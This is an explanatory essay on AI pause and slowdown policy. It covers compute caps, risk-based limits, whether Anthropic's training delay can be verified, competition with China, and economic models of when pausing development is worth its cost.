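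Auditors can count chips more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is. A limit on computing power also treats all frontier companies alike, so a hostile government would have a harder time using it against one of them. But a constant limit gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project expects time to be more valuable later, when the risk of moving too fast is higher and smarter models can help with alignment research.

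For that reason, the group's summer proposal described a limit on risk itself as the ideal. Independent assessors with an employee's access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below, say, 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42%. By comparison, American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

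By December, Lifland thought that using safety cases to set the pace of development was the wrong approach for now. The summer proposal had already included a warning that this approach needs competent assessors and that companies would press them to report low risks. It is reasonable to prefer chip limits in the meantime, because nobody has yet shown that an assessor can tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 5%.

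Some proposals combine the two approaches or adjust the limit over time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests a hard cap on research computing power, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs as a backstop. felipecalerof, who wrote it, argues against an absolute pause because nobody can time one precisely. If the cap rises at an adjustable rate, a government can slow progress more as it learns when the most dangerous period is coming.

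### Can anyone check?

Outsiders know about Anthropic's delay mainly from Anthropic. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a false public statement would be risky because somebody inside the company would probably expose it.

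Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October before its stock market listing, is better evidence. In it, the company disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The filing doesn't show how inconvenient the change was.

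The 14-day rule is harder to check, because safety work is exempt and much research makes models both safer and more useful. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can do both. Anthropic itself decides how to classify each project. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei writes that an evaluator could judge this, but does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log of who used the model.

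Embedded evaluators could close much of this gap. Someone with an employee's access could see when a training run starts and which projects use a new model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but thezvi thinks their access falls short of the promise, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Readers of AI Futures Project's proposal also raised the problem that AI evaluators rely on voluntary access, which a company can withdraw as soon as an audit would interfere with training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of entry and can arrive unannounced. Amodei's proposed law would give AI evaluators similar legal standing, and Lifland supports that part of it.

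### Google, incumbents and China

While Anthropic waited, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases are weak evidence of how much training Google did in those weeks, because the models were already finished. But they illustrate the problem described in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Even if every company thought a slowdown would make AI safer, none would want to go first and lose customers, investors and researchers to the others. Amodei proposes solving this with a law that binds every company.

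Critics suspect that such a law would protect the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that regulation aimed at developers with large legal teams lets those developers write the rules and keep newcomers out. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford testing, evaluators and a long wait, while a challenger would face the same costs with far less money.

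This is a good objection to the testing and auditing requirements, but a weaker one to the waiting period. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a challenger that is still catching up would not have to wait. A law worded the same way would burden the leaders most.

Anthropic's lobbying gives critics another reason for distrust. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, reported by Politico in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let the government halt a model only through a federal judge, and only if there was an imminent risk of very large damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy official soon said the company would change the wording on state law, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most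 areas.

Competition with China limits how long the US can slow down alone. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's view that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

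The usable American lead may be longer than it looks, because Chinese developers gain a lot by training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, but 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. On these figures, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would fit within the American lead, but the many years that Lifland wants would not.

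How much a slowdown shrinks the lead also depends on which activities it stops. If American companies hold back releases, Chinese developers have fewer new models to learn from. But a waiting period does not by itself delay a release, so a rival abroad could start learning from a new model while the company that built it was still barred from using it in capability research.

Qian doubts that any lead will feel big enough. In Washington, she met people who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down. She asked how big it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, people can always put off slowing down to get a larger lead.

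### A full stop or no limit at all

Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and that making the risk very small will take many years. A pause would allow more time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

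The AI Futures Project suggests that a simple way to pause development is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. People would keep the products they have. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models could support years of innovation even if frontier development stopped today.

Amodei opposes stopping development because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out it was wrong, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause by every relevant country and company.

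One of StanislavKrym's readers used numbers to argue against Anthropic stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when somebody else does, Anthropic should stay in the race. But this assumes that Anthropic's departure wouldn't change the 60% figure. If leaving slowed the race enough to raise that figure above 80%, it would be the better choice.

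Opponents of any limit see government as the greater danger. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores how to align the regulators, who would have the power to shut it down. Several readers of the AI Futures Project's proposal argued that officials could use an emergency to gain lasting control over the technology, and that if AI is as dangerous as its critics say, it matters even more that the West develops it first. One reader wanted users, not developers, to be liable for harm.

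They also doubt that AI will improve itself as quickly as Amodei fears. Shortages of chips and energy, slow organisations and diminishing returns could hold it back even without a law. Tech Trenches accepts METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but reports that its author avoided the newest Claude for everyday programming during most of that period.

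Delay can also harm people. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a rule that set this back by several months would lead to the deaths of people who would otherwise have been cured.

Lifland concedes that decisions to block a model would involve contested judgments and "many huge problems", but he trusts companies even less to weigh risks to the public against their own profits. Doubts about self-improvement weaken the case for a full stop much more than the case for a waiting period, which would do little harm if AI does not speed up research. The argument about medicine is harder to answer. Existing models can help with some of that research during the wait, but nobody knows how many of the cures depend on stronger ones.

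## How much warning a decision to pause needs

If delaying development can lead to deaths, a pause should not start earlier than necessary. But a pause that starts after a model has become dangerous comes too late to serve its main purpose. The right time to start depends on how fast models' abilities are growing, how well anyone can measure them, and how much harm the pause would prevent.

### The time between a warning and a stop

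Suppose it takes L days to test a model, agree on what the results mean and carry out a decision, while ability doubles every d days. Before anything stops, ability grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

so the trigger has to be at least that far below the danger level. The table applies METR's doubling times to several invented lags.

| Lag | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
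| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 137 days | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| One year | 3.6 | 6.9 | 17 |
| Two years | 13 | 48 | 290 |

A company that can act within a month needs only a small margin. At the middle rate, a legislature that takes two years to act would have to start when models had about a fiftieth of the dangerous ability. Few people would see a reason to act that early, so the rules have to be in place before a model reaches the trigger, leaving only the testing and the final decision for then.

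The margin also depends on estimating the doubling time correctly. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours. A planner with a 137-day lag who expects a doubling every 196 days sets the trigger at about 25 hours. If ability actually doubles every 89 days, models pass 40 hours after only 62 days, 75 days before the process is finished.

Measured ability also rises in steps, because people can only test models that exist. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 had 2.25 times the horizon of the model before it. If one model falls just short of the trigger and the next improves by that much, the new model's horizon is already about 2.25 times the trigger when the 137 days begin. At the middle rate, the margin then has to be about 4.6 instead of 2.1, so the trigger has to be below 9 hours.

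All of this assumes that development continues during the lag. If developers stop work on stronger models until the results are in, they need no margin for the lag. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly does this, as would requiring developers to complete a safety case before continuing. But stopping also delays harmless models.

### Errors worth months of progress

METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about eleven months of progress, more than twice the 137-day lag.

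With a limit of 40 hours, a developer who stops as soon as the tests cannot rule out a breach would have stopped at Mythos Preview. One who waits until the whole interval is above 40 hours would continue for another 2.2 doublings, or about nine months, if later intervals are proportionally as wide. As with Claude Opus 4, the outcome depends on what the developer does when the tests are inconclusive.

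Lowering the score that triggers a pause catches more of the dangerous models but also stops more of the harmless ones. Suppose that measurement errors, counted in doublings, follow a bell curve with a 95% interval 2.7 doublings wide. A model exactly at the limit has an even chance of scoring below it. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer has to lower the trigger by about 1.1 doublings. But a model with only half the ability at the limit would then trigger a pause 57% of the time, up from 7%. More accurate tests would reduce both kinds of error, but measuring time horizons more accurately requires many more long tasks.

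### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause pays for itself if

p × H × s > C

Here p is the chance that the next model crosses the danger level, H is the harm if it does, s is the share of that harm the pause would avert, and C is the cost of the pause, including the benefits it delays.

Suppose p is 10% and H is $500 billion, which is within the range Amodei feared from a hijacked internet. The expected harm is then $50 billion, so a pause that costs $5 billion has to avert at least 10% of it to be worthwhile. The table shows what four people might conclude if they agree on everything except s.

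| What they expect from the pause | Share averted | Expected benefit | Worth $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff fix the main weaknesses, and the fixes last | 50% | $25 billion | Yes |
| Some fixes help, but rivals catch up within months | 12% | $6 billion | Barely |
| Nobody knows how to use the time | 2% | $1 billion | No |
| A less careful rival takes the lead | −5% | −$2.5 billion | No |

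Many arguments about pausing are about this share. In Amodei's view, it was close to zero in 2023, and in Barnett's view, the hardware overhang could make it negative. Lifland's estimate for the six-week training delay suggests that the share would be small in that case too, unless the weights also become much harder to steal.

Better tests of ability would not settle these disagreements, because they mainly help estimate p. Estimating s requires evidence about what people do with the time, such as how many serious flaws they repair and whether competitors slow down too.

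### Waiting before a step that nobody can reverse

The formula treats a pause as a single choice, but people may learn something while they wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build in a wild valley. They showed that when development is irreversible and better information is on the way, even a planner who does not mind risk has an extra reason to wait, because waiting keeps open the option to build later.

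Deciding when to release a model's weights is similar to deciding when to pause development. In an invented example, releasing the weights this year brings an immediate benefit of 10. Next year, that release brings either a benefit of 100, with a probability of 70%, or a harm of 150, with a probability of 30%. The expected value is 10 + 70 − 45, or 35, so by this simple calculation the developer should release. But if a year of testing would reveal which outcome is coming, the developer can wait and release only in the good case. Waiting then has an expected value of 70, twice that of releasing now.

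The conclusion reverses if any of several assumptions fails. If the year of testing reveals nothing, waiting is worth only 25, and releasing now is better. If the developer could withdraw the model before it did harm, releasing now would be worth 80. Releasing now is also better if its immediate benefit is above 45 in this example, because that outweighs the value of the information.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Patients who die during a delay do not benefit from a later cure, and a company that loses its lead may never regain it. The argument therefore supports waiting only when the harm from going ahead is much larger than the harm from delay, or harder to undo.

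David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in society that changing it is slow and expensive. He therefore advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. On this view, offering a model through the developer's own servers is better than publishing its weights, because the developer can still switch it off. The advice is less helpful for deciding whether to train a model, since much of the danger comes from what the finished model can do before anyone reacts.

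### Late evidence and the missing fire alarm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls its version of Collingridge's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* describes a choice between waiting for perfect evidence, which is not always possible, and acting on too little, which has its own risks. The law firm Wiggin quotes the report as saying that progress to 2030 could plausibly plateau, continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". A planner who accepts that range cannot use a single doubling time in the lag calculation.

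Some evidence comes too late for the decision it was meant to inform, as with the long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported. Such a trial can still help with later decisions if it rules out a whole kind of danger or shows which cheaper tests are reliable.

Yudkowsky gave a different reason why people might act too late in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The essay describes an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were waiting. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those in groups responded much less often because they did not want to look foolish. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What’s a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it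 solves this problem because everyone who hears it knows that reacting is socially acceptable.

He expected no such signal for AGI, because important technologies have often seemed decades away, even to scientists, five years before they arrived. One reader of the essay objected that AI has had the opposite problem, because people had been calling it "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. Both kinds of error have happened, so an expert's confidence that AGI is near or far is weak evidence by itself.

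A capability threshold agreed in advance could partly serve as a fire alarm. If several developers promise to stop at the same test result, none has to persuade the others that the danger is real before stopping. But people tolerate frequent false fire alarms because leaving a building takes only a few minutes, and a training pause would be far more disruptive.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A test flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones, which produces about 5 true alarms and 19 false ones. Each pause costs $5 billion, as before, and a dangerous model would do $500 billion of harm. Pausing at every alarm is still worthwhile if pausing a dangerous model averts more than about 5% of that harm, even though four in five alarms are false. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't by itself show that a trigger is too sensitive.

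However, each false alarm may make people less willing to respond to the next. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people may conclude that a premature pause was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. People who give warnings can also lose credibility if they are ignored and no catastrophe follows. Even the threat of regulation can discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

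A less disruptive first response would reduce these harms. An initial alarm could require extra monitoring or a short waiting period, and developers would stop training only if they found stronger evidence. This works if they can gather that evidence quickly, because the model's ability keeps growing in the meantime.

### Why faster progress can favour slower adoption

Economists have built several formal models of this choice. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one that may cause a disaster. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how good the new technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming.

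When damages are large, a sector should switch only if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain in output. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate of disaster if one is going to happen, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the value lost in that case. It depends on the damage δ, the growth rates g_N and g_O, and the discount rate ρ, which is how much less people value output for each year of waiting.

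In a hypothetical example, a sector produces 1 unit with the old technology and 1.5 with the new, a gain of 0.5. Let λ be 10%, η 50%, ρ 5%, g_O 1%, α 1 and δ 2. If the new technology grows by 3% a year and people think a disaster has a 20% chance, the expected loss is 1.0, which exceeds the gain, so the sector should wait. If they put the chance at 8%, the expected loss falls to 0.4, and the sector should switch. But if the new technology grows by 4% a year, the expected loss with an 8% chance of disaster is 0.7, and the sector should wait.

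Faster growth is a reason for caution because it makes a disaster worse, and because a short delay gives up little compared with a very large future benefit. Early on, faster growth can also speed up adoption, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman show that after some point the reasons for caution outweigh this effect.

The result depends heavily on irreversibility. If sectors could always switch back, η would be zero and each should switch as soon as the new technology was better. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. If people learn mainly from use, they learn less by waiting.

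The model's most important limit for the question of pausing is that it assumes the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone adopts it. It therefore supports restricted releases and slow deployment much more directly than a halt to training. It also gives a reason not to let companies set the pace, since they will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. If the government cannot tax each sector separately, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

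Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) drops the assumption that regulators know how people learn. It finds that the rule with the best worst-case result is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation. This result is useful for AI, where people disagree about how informative the tests are.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares economic growth with the chance that AI kills everyone. In his simplest model, AI raises income by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. People should keep using it as long as

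yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For Americans, Jones puts that value at about six. At a yearly risk of 1%, the left side is 6%, so they should continue. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when it reaches ten years of consumption.

In Jones's model, how long people should use AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, if γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, they should stop immediately in both cases, because the expected yearly loss from extinction risk (12%) is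 greater than the yearly gain from growth (10%). Jones calls these two risk levels "completely made up". Nobody can measure the yearly risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%, so the model can't be used to decide whether to pause.

In a second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives infinite income | Growth of 10%, and death rates halve |
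|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite income hardly raises the acceptable risk, because money can only improve a life so much. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a great deal. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly wealth should therefore be far more cautious than someone who expects it to cure diseases.

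Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite income, no health benefit and γ at 2, the extra weight lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also halves death rates, the extra weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because all those generations would live longer.

These models leave out safety research, so in them a delay cannot make AI safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall. Houlden added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma'* and, after correcting an error in the code in August 2025, found that pausing was optimal in some cases.

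### Waiting for safety research while people die

Bostrom asks how long to wait before launching a superintelligence if safety research steadily lowers the risk, counting only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and about 170,000 people die every day before the launch. He assumes that a successful launch would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years.

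In his basic model, the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, r is how fast research lowers that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. The posted version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

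| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are shortest when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the starting risk is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if research lowers the risk by at least about 1.9 percentage points in that year.

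That figure would be much smaller for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* weighs the danger of launching against the other catastrophes that could strike while people wait. If, for illustration, those catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of happening each year and the launch risk is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by as little as 0.08 percentage points. The two views differ more than twentyfold on how much a year's wait must lower the risk, even if they agree on every fact about AI.

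Smaller changes can also reverse the result. With a starting risk of 50% and research that lowers it by 1% a year, people should launch at once if they value all future years equally, but wait 29 years if they discount the future by 3% a year. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, launching immediately would beat never launching only when the risk was below 33%, compared with 97% in the basic model.

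In *full speed ahead*, the statistician Haggstrom calls the position he sees in Bostrom's paper accelerationist and, in present circumstances, "abhorrent". Haggstrom is 58 and counts his own survival among the things at stake, so his interests are among those the model is supposed to represent. Bostrom says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

Bostrom's more detailed model is more favourable to pausing, but only after AGI arrives, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have an AGI to study, and that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and more slowly after that. Amodei expects a similar benefit from studying current models. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause ranges from none to 1.3 years across eight scenarios, and is 3.6 months in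 four of them.

Test results can change how long a pause should be. In one scenario, being able to test delays the launch by a year and a half on average and lowers the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years at slightly higher risk, because good results let people stop waiting. These gains depend on decision-makers being willing to act on the results, and a company under commercial pressure may act only on the good ones.

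A late pause also leaves very little time to decide. If a company took 137 days to agree on a 3.6-month pause, and deployed the system in the meantime, the period when the pause would have been most useful would be over before the pause began.
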